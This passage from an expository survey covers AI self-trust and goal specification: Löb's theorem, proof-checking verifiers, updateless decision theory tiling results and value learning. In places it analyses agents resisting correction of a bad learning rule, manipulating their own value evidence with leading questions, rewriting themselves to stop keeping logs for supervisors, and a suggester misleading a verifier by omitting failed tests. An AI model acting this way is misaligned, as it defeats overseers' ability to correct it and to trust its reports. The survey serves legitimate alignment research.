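Weaver's remedy is to add a predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The theory may infer from A that A is assertible, but it may not infer A from A's being assertible. It can then prove, without contradiction, that everything it proves is assertible. In each of the four cases, M can at least conclude that A is assertible. Weaver also proved that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. Designers can therefore safely let M act on an arithmetic statement when it has proved that the statement is assertible.

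In this scheme, the designers write the step from "assertible" to action into M's rule, because M's theory cannot justify it. They justify the step by their own belief that the original theory is sound. The guarantee covers arithmetic, which is enough to describe how programs run, but not the physical world.

### Suggesters and verifiers

Designers can extend the proof gate from rewrites to every action by splitting an agent into an untrusted suggester and a small, trusted verifier. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that the action secures *G*. The verifier takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise takes a default action. If the suggester can affect the world only through the verifier, a fault in the suggester can waste time but cannot cause a forbidden action.

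This design makes some self-modification easy. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that accepts an update if it passes two checks. A proof must show that the new version is safe until its next update, and a code comparison must show that the part that handles updates, including the proof checker, is unchanged. People have to establish once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true, but the system never has to establish this itself. The obstacle returns when an update may also change the checker.

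The division works because logic is monotonic, which means that new information never invalidates a proof. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments on his post that probabilistic reasoning lacks this property, so the design does not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility. Suppose a suggester recommends a new version and truthfully reports that the version passed 20 tests, but omits 80 that it failed. A verifier that checks only what it receives would approve the version. To avoid this, it would have to look for missing evidence itself, and it would no longer be small and simple.

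### An implementation in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar built the logical part of a system that could change its own checker. They used HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), which is a standard language for computer-checked mathematics. They started from a description of HOL written in HOL, so they had to distinguish the inner HOL they were studying from the outer HOL in which they proved things about it. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved the inner logic sound and shown that a working proof checker implements it faithfully.

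Soundness means that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model, where a model is a collection of objects that satisfies the logic's axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a particular model and proves that a given statement φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it. It then follows in the outer logic that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof.

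This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the outer logic, unlike the inner logic, assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. The program can produce "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" even for a false φ, but this is harmless because the inner logic cannot prove the false statement.

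One such cardinal is enough to trust proofs that assume none. With *n* + 1 of them, each larger than the last, the outer logic can trust proofs that assume *n*. For a self-replacing system this would be the series of weakening theories again, so Fallenstein and Kumar used the number of cardinals in the role of κ. Every update *v* must come with a proof of this statement:

for every *t*, if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, then *v* is safe for *t* updates

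To trust the proof, the system needs one more cardinal than the proof assumes. But installing *v* uses up one update, so the system only has to show that *v* is safe for one update fewer than it is itself. These two changes cancel out, so the system can prove the same statement about itself as it requires of *v*. Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism.

The designers still have to assume that *t* nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every *t*. This follows from the existence of a still larger infinite size, a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists often assume. Nobody has found a contradiction in that assumption, though no proof from weaker axioms can rule one out. For an engineer, the risk that it is false is probably small compared with the risk of a bad specification.

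With these assumptions, a system using Fallenstein and Kumar's method could accept a checker that proves new statements, provided the checker comes with a proof that those statements are true. The Milawa prover, by contrast, accepts a new checker only if the old one could prove everything the new one accepts. But Fallenstein and Kumar built only the principle and left the construction of a self-modifying system to future work.

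### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach studied the obstacle using epistemic logic, which philosophers and game theorists use to describe what rational agents know and believe. Here, "the agent knows φ" replaces Prov(φ). The most widely used logic of knowledge, S5, includes the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ". S5 also satisfies Löb's conditions once the agent can think about sentences that refer to themselves, such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3". By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement, including false ones.

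KD45, the standard logic of belief, requires that an agent never believe a contradiction, but not that its beliefs be true. This rule implies "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because the "if" part is always false. The agent believes this implication, so by Löb's theorem it believes the contradiction, which the rule forbids. Ahrenbach shows that two other well-known logics also fail.

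Forbidding sentences that refer to themselves would avoid the obstacle, but Ahrenbach rejects this because people can understand such sentences and an advanced AI presumably could too. Giving up the principle that knowledge is true would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. Distribution and necessitation are standard in logics of this type, so the natural condition to give up is introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with relaxed axioms that avoid the obstacle.

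A logic of knowledge without introspection may be a reasonable model of people, who often don't know what they know. It is less useful for an agent whose knowledge consists of proofs in T. If T proves φ, a computer can check the proof, and T contains enough arithmetic to describe that check, so T also proves that φ is provable in T. Designers cannot remove this introspection by choosing other axioms for knowledge. To use a logic without it, they would have to build an agent that relies on something other than provability.

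### Do real systems need this kind of trust?

An AI might become very capable without changing every part of itself. Its designers could fix one level, such as the proof checker or the algorithm that trains a network, and let everything above it change. They could then establish by their own reasoning that the fixed level is sound. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested an AI with fixed procedures for thinking and deciding and a changeable store of beliefs, but noted that its goal may make sense only in terms of beliefs that later change.

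One reply is that a level fixed in the design may not stay in control. The system may build a second agent without that level, as Omohundro's AI did. If the changeable part is a trained network, nobody can yet rule out that it contains processes that plan improvements of their own.

Another reply is that an agent needs self-trust even if it never edits its code. Weaver's machine could not act on its own proof that a proof existed. A second commenter argued that the important ability is to foresee that new evidence will change one's beliefs and improve one's decisions. An agent with this ability may decide to gather information because it expects to use it well. Designers can instead build in a rule that information is good, but the agent then cannot judge whether the rule works.

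The case for a fixed level is strong where a small checker guards everything that matters, because a system can improve a great deal without changing its logic. The main drawback is that the system can never adopt new axioms without human help. The replies are stronger for an AI that must reason about its own future decisions to plan at all.

A more basic doubt is whether advanced AI will act on proofs. In an August 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein called the proof-based agent a toy model and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. She still thought the work had a decent chance of being relevant, because Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference that includes Turing's on the halting problem, and similar arguments affect simple ways of reasoning about probability. She also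 expected a real system to use proofs for part of its work. It might rely on methods that merely tend to work for image recognition, where it can recover from a mistake, but not for the code that checks future rewrites.

The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Fallenstein about a suggestion by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Steinhardt proposed a statistical process in which all the failures are correlated with one another, so that the total risk can stay low over a very long series of steps even if every step involves some chance. Fallenstein agreed that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps. But she said most steps would still need extremely high confidence, which experiments cannot supply because nobody can simulate what an early rewrite will lead to once the AI is far more powerful.

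Another reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that there may be ten billion equally likely models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The post had already defended work on simplified problems with a comparison to chess. A description of how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give that description does not understand the problem well enough to write the program. This is a good defence of studying simple models, but it does not show that proof-based agents are the right simple model. Yudkowsky considered the extension to probabilistic agents a deeper problem than the Löbian obstacle, and the 2013 draft left it open.

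## Trusting a successor without proof: results for probabilistic agents

An agent that acts only on proofs has to prove that its successor's proofs are correct, which Löb's theorem prevents. An agent that maximises expected utility can approve a successor that it expects to make mistakes, as long as leaving decisions to the successor looks at least as good on average as anything the agent could do instead.

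For example, an agent must choose tomorrow between two jobs, A and B. It is sure that A is worth 5. B is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and the agent expects to learn which overnight, so today it values B at 5 as well. If it commits to either job today, it expects 5. If it leaves the choice open, its successor will pick B when B is worth 9 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. The agent therefore has a good reason to leave the choice to its successor, even though it cannot predict which job the successor will pick.

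The calculation relies on a reflection principle, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states for agents that refine their values. The value an agent assigns to an action now should equal the average of the values it expects to assign after more careful thought. An agent that expected its successor to overrate B would violate this principle and might prefer to decide today.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

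In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose we replace "T proves φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 90%", and let φ be the statement 0 = 1. An agent that is almost certain that 0 ≠ 1, and knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, can prove that it does not give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%. It can therefore prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would then have to prove 0 = 1, but it doesn't have to and can go on to disprove it.

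Löb's argument fails for probabilistic agents at the introspection step. A theory that proves a statement also proves that it does so, but a probabilistic agent can know its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Consider the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 30%". It is false if the agent gives it exactly 30% and true if the agent gives it 29%. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would know whether the sentence was true, and would then have to change the probability it gave. The margin avoids this contradiction because an agent whose probability is close to 30% can't be certain whether it is below 30%.

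Armstrong removed an argument against self-trust, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that he did not show that any agent would trust its successor. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, also from 2013, MIRI researchers described a system of probabilities that could refer to itself, but warned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Using probabilities also does not remove the limits on general verifiers that Moser and colleagues proved.

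### A rewrite worth $45

Some probabilistic agents have a clear reason to rewrite themselves. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules.

Most decision theories tell an agent to update, which means revising its probabilities on the evidence and then choosing the best action. Once such an agent has seen heads, it can no longer win the $100, so it refuses to pay. Before the toss, it can foresee this refusal, so it expects to earn nothing. If it rewrote itself to pay on heads, it would expect to earn 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45.

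Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict. An updateless agent judges every action by its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. If *p* is the prior, *o* an observation and π(*o*) the agent's response to it, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

E_p(*u* | π(*o*) = *a*)

This is the expected utility of being an agent that responds to *o* with *a*. When the agent sees heads, it compares an expected $45 from paying with $0 from refusing, so it pays.

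| Agent | Expects if it leaves itself alone | Expects if it rewrites itself to pay | Gain from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on evidence | $0 | $45 | $45 |
| Updateless | $45 | $45 | $0 |

Hibbard's theorem that an agent keeps its own program does not cover this case, because it assumes that the environment cannot read that program. The assumption is doubtful for software, because anyone with a copy of an AI can run it to see what it would do. An agent that hands over $10 for nothing in return looks foolish to many people, but Demski and colleagues describe it as serving all of its possible selves, including the one that sees tails. Its advantage for designers is that it has no incentive to become a different kind of agent.

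### Trust as leaving a choice alone

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to change the other's choices, it does not prefer to. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible changes. The definition can apply to a predecessor and its successor, or to people and an AI, in either direction. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not interfere when they tried to correct it.

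In this model, a policy gives a response to every possible observation, and observations include the agent's memory. A self-modifying action affects the world like any other action, but it also fixes the agent's response to some other observation. Every such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to.

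UDT 1.1, a version of UDT, chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent doesn't have to trust a successor, because it has already settled every later response, and no real agent could compute that much in advance.

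The older UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately while remaining uncertain about the others, which is more realistic but can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes with probability *q* that its other press will be red, it expects to earn 5*q* dollars by pressing red and 10(1 − *q*) by pressing green. It therefore presses red whenever *q* is more than two-thirds, and may earn only $5. Such an agent would gain from being rewritten to press green both times.

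Any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude these traps. Demski and colleagues at first assumed directly that the agent never falls into one, which again made the proof very short. But they admitted that the agent then trusted itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

### The main theorem

Their main theorem asks the agent to reason about how it will decide. Take an agent with one decision today and another tomorrow. Today it can take a self-modifying action *m*, which fixes tomorrow's response as *f*. Let *m*₀ be the harmless double of *m*. Write E(*x*, *y*) for the expected utility, according to the prior, of doing *x* today and *y* tomorrow, and E(*x*) for the expected utility of doing *x* today and leaving tomorrow open. The theorem has five assumptions:

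- *Limited self-modification:* each self-modifying action fixes exactly one other response, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness:* E(*m*) = E(*m*₀, *f*). A rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then doing of one's own accord what it would have forced.
- *Faith in joint argmax:* the agent does not know tomorrow's half of the best pair of actions, but it values "whatever that half turns out to be" at least as highly as the best pair it could name.
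- *Action coordination:* the agent is certain that the best response tomorrow, considered alone, is also tomorrow's half of the best pair. This excludes the trap with the buttons.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, although it may not know which action the rule will select.

The proof is a chain that starts from E(*m*). In each line, *x* is whichever ordinary action today makes the value highest.

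| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| E(*m*) = E(*m*₀, *f*) | fine-grained fairness |
| ≤ E(*x*, *y*) for the best pair *x*, *y* | *m*₀ and *f* are one of the available pairs |
| ≤ E(*x*, tomorrow's half of the best pair) | faith in joint argmax |
| = E(*x*, the response that looks best tomorrow) | action coordination |
| = E(*x*) | knowledge of the decision procedure |

Therefore, no self-modifying action has a higher value than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without having to predict its own future actions, unlike the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues.

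The result depends mostly on the third assumption. It rules out, for example, a delivery robot that values taking the north road tomorrow at 7 but values "whichever road I choose tomorrow" at only 6 because it doubts its own judgement. Such a robot would gain 1 by committing to the north road today. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that this almost amounts to predicting the successor.

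They call all their results "mathematical sketches". A reader can check the chain above in a few minutes, but some of its lines contain the agent's expectations about its own expectations. A finished theorem would need a theory of probability that handles such expectations without contradiction. Such a theory exists, but no computer could carry out its calculations.

### What an indifferent agent may do

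Under the theorem, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, but it may be indifferent. In the coin problem, an updateless agent expects $45 whether it leaves itself alone or fixes its response as "pay", so it may do either.

A change of this kind doesn't lower the agent's expected utility, but the designers may still lose something if they care about a property that the utility function does not include. If an agent keeps a log for its supervisors and gains no utility from doing so, a rewrite that stops the logging is as good by the agent's measure as one that continues it, and the theorem does not rule it out. Designers could require the agent to break ties in favour of staying as it is, as Hibbard did, or subtract a small penalty *c* from the utility of every self-modification. With the penalty, the chain would begin with E(*m*) = E(*m*₀, *f*) − *c*, and every rewrite would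 be strictly worse than the best ordinary action.

The fairness assumption leaves a more serious gap because it ignores the resources that thinking uses. Suppose working out tomorrow's response uses electricity worth 3, while a response fixed today uses none. The rewrite is worth 3 more than its harmless double, so the agent prefers to make it. Saving effort is one of the main reasons a real system would improve its own code, so the theorem leaves out much of ordinary self-improvement.

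It also covers only rewrites that change a single response. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this restriction a lot, but not completely. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

### Reasoners that have not finished thinking

The agent in the theorem is also logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent may know the definition of the square root of 2 but not its quintillionth decimal digit, and should reasonably give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory instead requires the agent to be certain of the digit, because the digit follows from the definition.

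*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a model of such reasoners. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast. The prices must not let any trader make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20% for one distant digit after another, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling the shares, so the price has to settle near 10%.

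An earlier tool, the reflective oracle, also let probabilistic agents reason about agents like themselves. But *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for research partners, explains that this tool assumes a computation can look ahead to the result of any computation, including itself. An agent with that ability can foresee everything its successor will do, so it does not need trust.

Sam Eisenstat proved what *Seeking Collaborators* calls a "limited tiling result" for agents based on logical induction. His agent chooses 0 or 1 at every turn, and a known formula assigns a utility to the infinite sequence of choices. At each turn, the agent picks the number that the logical inductor's market expects to lead to more utility. He showed that the agent eventually expects no gain, or a loss, from letting any other fast program make a fixed number of its next choices, say ten. The gain is measured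 relative to how much those choices can still affect the utility. One step of the proof remains informal.

Eisenstat assumed that the agent learns to value "I choose an action" as highly as the particular action it will choose, even if B made some of its recent choices. This assumption fails in a hostile environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 only if the real choice differs from the simulated one. The agent always gets 0 when it chooses for itself, although each possible choice on its own looks worth 1/2. If the environment keeps simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself.

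The theorem also requires that the agent can work out B's choices in advance, so B cannot be as complex as the agent or base its choices on probabilities the agent will assign later. The theorem therefore does not cover the successors that matter most for self-improvement.

The fixed number of turns cannot simply grow with time either. To trust itself for ten turns, the agent has to trust itself at each of them, and every extra turn adds conditions it may not have learned yet. The agent is like a swimmer who believes that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stays ashore for fear of giving up halfway. Experience helps only to a limited extent, because an agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is usually such an action.

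Eisenstat's utility formula depends only on what the agent does, so it cannot describe the coin problem, where the payment depends on a prediction. Combining logical induction with UDT would address both difficulties, but UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that stuck to them would commit to guesses made before it had done any thinking. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent can change its probabilities somewhat without fully updating on the evidence.

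Demski and colleagues want the agent to behave as though it had updated whenever that does no harm. In their example, the predictor's coin is biased by an unknown amount, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay. They conjecture that extra conditions on a logical inductor would produce this behaviour and lead to a tiling theorem, but they have not proved it.

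### Attempts to do without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience* extends the main theorem to an agent that can misjudge how good its later choice will be. If the agent undervalues that choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from its rewards, and proves that the agent's average preference for self-modification tends to zero.

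That average can be small even if the agent sometimes strongly prefers to rewrite itself. Suppose it prefers a rewrite by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is indifferent in all the others. After a million rounds, it has preferred a rewrite 1,000 times, but the average is only 0.001. It could have rewritten itself in any of those rounds, and a single rewrite may be enough to lose the property the designers wanted to keep.

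The result also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices fit together. Suppose that action A is better than B today whatever the agent does tomorrow:

| | Then X tomorrow | Then Y tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A today | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B today | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the agent expects to follow A with Y and B with X, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. It would then gain from a rewrite that committed it to A followed by X. The paper can exclude this case by assuming that the agent's response to one observation gives no information about its response to the other.

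Alternatively, the agent can learn the true values by repeatedly trying every combination of actions, but less and less often. It does not have to carry out an irreversible rewrite, since it can pretend to make the change and then take the action that the change would have forced. This removes the assumptions about the table but conflicts with some safety requirements, because an agent that must never overwrite a file cannot try every action to find out how good each one is. The proof also assumes that predecessor and successor share one system of prices, and does not cover the case where the successor has its own.

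Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes a different assumption. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. In *Communication & Trust*, the agent thinks any action might disrupt its own computation, as in the Mars rover example. The January 2026 *understanding trust project update* calls this an incremental improvement.

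### When should one learner trust another?

Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. Demski now proposes to study agents that do update, as a model closer to what happens in leading AI companies (*Abram Demski*, MATS fellowship programme). One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and a second represents the progress of AI. The problem is to find when the first should trust the second. *What comes with cheap math?* describes an attempt to solve it by carrying over results from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophical study of when to rely on someone else's judgement.

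*Seeking Collaborators* gives a reason for the change of direction. Demski suspected that researchers could completely solve tiling for logical inductors and still learn little about when people should trust an AI, because that work mainly concerns systems whose values are fixed precisely from the start. A predecessor and its copy share a utility function, but people are often unsure of their own values and may not even describe the world in the same terms as an AI.

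## Ways of supplying the content of the goal

The theorems about self-trust hold for any utility function, so they don't help designers choose one. Designers could write the goal out, have the system learn it from evidence, or define it as whatever people would want after long reflection. They could also give the system a goal under which it accepts correction, or a further goal about how its goals may change. These proposals differ in what designers have to write down, how much of that a verifier can check, and what happens to it when the system rewrites itself.

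### Writing the goal out

The simplest proposal is a fixed list of rules or a formula for *u*. A verifier can do more with this than with any other proposal. The proof about the chess program works for any formula the planner maximises, and a realistic agent keeps its formula through every rewrite, though it also keeps any mistakes in the formula.

Yudkowsky and colleagues expected mistakes because they thought human values were extremely complicated, in ways people cannot see by introspection. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI built to cure cancer that steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people for its experiments. Its makers wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but what counts as bad depends on a great deal of shared human knowledge. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible, if not impossible, to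 write out such intentions in full, even for simple tasks.

A formula gives zero weight to anything it omits. Suppose *u* counts cures. If one plan cures 1,000,000 people and another kidnaps 500 people and cures 1,000,001, the agent chooses the second plan. The designers could subtract 10 for each kidnapping, which lowers that plan's score to 995,001. But the agent's next plan may poison a river, and the formula still gives that harm no weight.

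A very intelligent system would probably work out what its makers had meant, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that knowing this would not make the system care. Similarly, people know that sexual pleasure evolved because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

Complexity is a bigger obstacle to writing a goal than to checking a proof about it. Experts could confirm that Mathlib's short statement of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, but nobody could confirm in the same way that a list of everything people care about was complete. Supporters of direct specification can reply that a system with a narrow job does not need the whole list. This reply is strong for a heater controller, which has only two actions, but weak for an agent that can choose its own methods, such as the one curing cancer.

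### Learning the goal from evidence

Programmers cannot write a rule that picks out pictures of cats, but they can write a system that learns to recognise cats from examples. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that an agent could learn values in a similar way. Hibbard also argued that rules cannot describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a formula for such an agent. The designers supply a set of candidate utility functions and a rule P(*U* | *h*), which gives the probability that candidate *U* is the right one after a history *h* of actions and observations. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

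Σ_h P(*h* | *a*) · Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*)

The first sum is over every history that could follow, and the second is over the candidate utility functions. The agent therefore scores each possible future by the utility functions that will seem right once that future has happened.

*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's proposal, illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. An agent that scored the future by its present, undecided values would score a delivery to either place at 0.5. Finding out first would lower this to 0.4, so the agent would deliver without finding out. Dewey's agent foresees that it will know the right destination after finding out, so it expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and finds out first.

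If *W*(*h*) is the second sum, Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*), Dewey's formula becomes Σ_h P(*h* | *a*) · *W*(*h*), which is ordinary expected utility. As the essay points out, a utility function that changes with the history is still a function of the history. This helps verification because an inspector can check that the program follows the learning rule and maximises *W*, and the theorem about realistic agents then applies to *W*. The agent's view of what is valuable can change while *W* stays the same.

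It also means that the agent will resist correction of a bad learning rule. Suppose the designers told the drone to treat the customer's calendar as conclusive, then discovered that it was out of date. A drone that stopped trusting the calendar would deliver to the wrong place according to the existing *W*, so the drone has a reason to refuse the correction. Soares and Fallenstein make the same criticism of value-uncertain agents in general, which would resist changes to the framework that handles their uncertainty.

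### Evidence that the agent can influence

A carelessly designed learning rule can also give the agent a reason to manipulate its own learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when this happens for some types of agent. Suppose the drone loses nothing by asking the customer where to deliver, and its rule accepts any answer as correct. Delivering to the office is worth 1, and delivering to the customer's home is worth 0.4 because the flight uses fuel worth 0.6. If a neutral question gets each answer half the time, the drone's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A leading question that gets the answer "office" 90% of the time raises this to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, so the drone asks the leading question.

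Designers can remove this incentive by requiring that no action change the average probability of any candidate. For every action *a* and candidate *U*,

Σ_o P(*o* | *a*) · P(*U* | *o*) = P(*U*)

where *o* is what the agent observes after the action. A rule meets this condition if it treats the answer as evidence about where the customer already is. Suppose everyone at work answers "work" to the leading question, and so do 80% of the people at home. After that answer there is still a 44% chance that the customer is at home. The drone now expects only 0.54 from the leading question, compared with 0.7 from the neutral one.

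A computer can check the condition for a finite model, but meeting it does not guarantee that the evidence leads to the right function. A rule that chose the drone's values by tossing a coin would also meet the condition if the drone could not affect the coin. Armstrong's remedy, which makes the agent indifferent to how its values turn out, has the same limitation.

More evidence doesn't help to choose between two candidate goals if it fits both equally well. Soares and Fallenstein imagine training an agent on many scenes of happy people, labelled good, and of suffering people, labelled bad. One candidate values happy people, while another values anything human-shaped that looks happy, including simple mechanical dolls. Each new scene multiplies the odds between the candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they give to its label. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however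 many scenes are added. If the rule favours simpler candidates, the agent may fill the world with dolls. A single labelled scene of smiling dolls would separate the two, but somebody has to think of including it. Soares and Fallenstein listed the open problem of how a system could find such gaps itself and ask about them.

Self-modification adds a difficulty because a real agent cannot examine every complete history. Suppose it looks only three years ahead. This year's version optimizes for years 1 to 3, but next year's will optimize for years 2 to 4 and may give up something in year 3 to gain more in year 4. This year's version would do better by its own measure if it rewrote its successor to ignore year 4. The essay compares the agent to a pleasure-seeker who spends a three-year loan at once and wants to stop his later self from worrying about repaying it. The proof about *W* therefore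 does not carry over to an agent that approximates Dewey's formula in this way.

Value learning requires less of designers than direct specification, because they only have to describe how evidence bears on values. But comparing it to labelling pictures of cats makes it look better than it is. People can see when a system has mislabelled a picture, but they may not recognise a mistaken value until the agent has acted on it.

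### What people would want after reflection

People are also an imperfect source of evidence about what they would want if they understood more. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, suggests defining the utility of a world as how good its author would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for humanity as a whole, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly that the AI should do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knows, could consider as many moral arguments as it can, and could reflect on and change themselves as it can. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also recommends theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

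A verifier cannot use any of these descriptions, because none is exact. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) thought that coherent extrapolated volition might be very difficult to implement and looked for easier substitutes.

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, tried to supply the missing precision. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described what he believed was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution. The definition has four parts:

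1. Take detailed images of one person's brain, and let H be the mathematical model of a brain that a brute-force search picks out as explaining them.
2. Let T be an imaginary environment containing a computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let H think in T for as long as necessary, with whatever help the computer can give, and then enter a number.
4. That number is the utility *U*, and the AI tries to make it as high as possible.

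The person in T can simulate worlds that contain the AI and choose the number according to how the AI behaves in them. Mathematics has already fixed this number, but an AI that reasons like an updateless agent would treat its own choice as also deciding what its simulated copy does, and therefore as influencing the number.

### An exact number that nobody can compute

A definition can pick out exactly one number even if nobody can calculate it. Let *x* be 1 if the four-step program based on Robin's theorem runs for ever, and 0 if it stops. This defined *x* exactly, but nobody knew its value until November 2026. *U* is much harder to calculate, because the person in T may start calculations of any length. No physical computer could follow the whole process, and no time limit set in advance would be sure to be long enough.

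However, the AI only has to judge which actions are likely to make *U* higher. It can do this without knowing *U*, just as a reasoner can assign probabilities to a digit of √2 that it has not computed. People can already predict that the person in T would give a low number to an AI that tortures anyone. Christiano argued that an AI that reasons as well as people do would predict this too.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal, responded by changing the definition slightly. In the critic's version, the designers delete the brain images and keep only a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is easy to calculate from the images but can't feasibly be reversed. The definition now begins with a search for the images that produce the code. *U* is the same number as before, and people still know that torture would lower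 it, but the AI cannot work this out from the definition alone. With a 256-bit code, it might have to try about 10^77 possibilities.

The reply was that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, and then borrow their methods or ask them. The critic thought the AI would first need a usable model of a person, which it might lack the computing power to build. People would also struggle to answer its questions, because they cannot define "torture" formally either. The critic's example shows that two exact definitions of the same number can differ greatly in usefulness. A proof that an AI is maximising *U* therefore does not show that the AI knows anything about what *U* favours.

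Under self-modification, this goal has an advantage over the diamond maximiser's. An ontology shift cannot make *U* meaningless, because *U* is defined by mathematics and a fixed set of data. If the predecessor and successor contain the same definition, they have the same *U*. They may estimate it differently, which is desirable when the successor reasons better, but a verifier would still have to show that the successor's estimates are no worse.

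Commenters also doubted that the person in T would enter a sensible number. Someone who had to think about a moral question for decades might become resentful or ill, or might use the computer for endless entertainment. Christiano answered that people in T could create pleasant surroundings and company for themselves. But he added that he would probably change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people if he discovered that he was one. Another worry was that the AI might seize resources to investigate *U* before it learned that *U* forbids this.

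*On the limits of idealized values* raises a more general problem. Different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and choosing between them seems to require the values that the procedure was supposed to provide. If one person in T would enter 0.9 and another 0.2 for the same behaviour, the definition gives no reason to prefer either person. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines a construction that uses many brains instead of one. It finds the utility function that each brain would arrive at if it made better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value", then combines these functions into one. When a reader asked how anyone could measure such distortions, the answer relied on people's higher-order preferences, meaning their preferences about what to value and how to decide. This reduces the circularity for people whose higher-order preferences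 are clear and consistent, but many people's are not.
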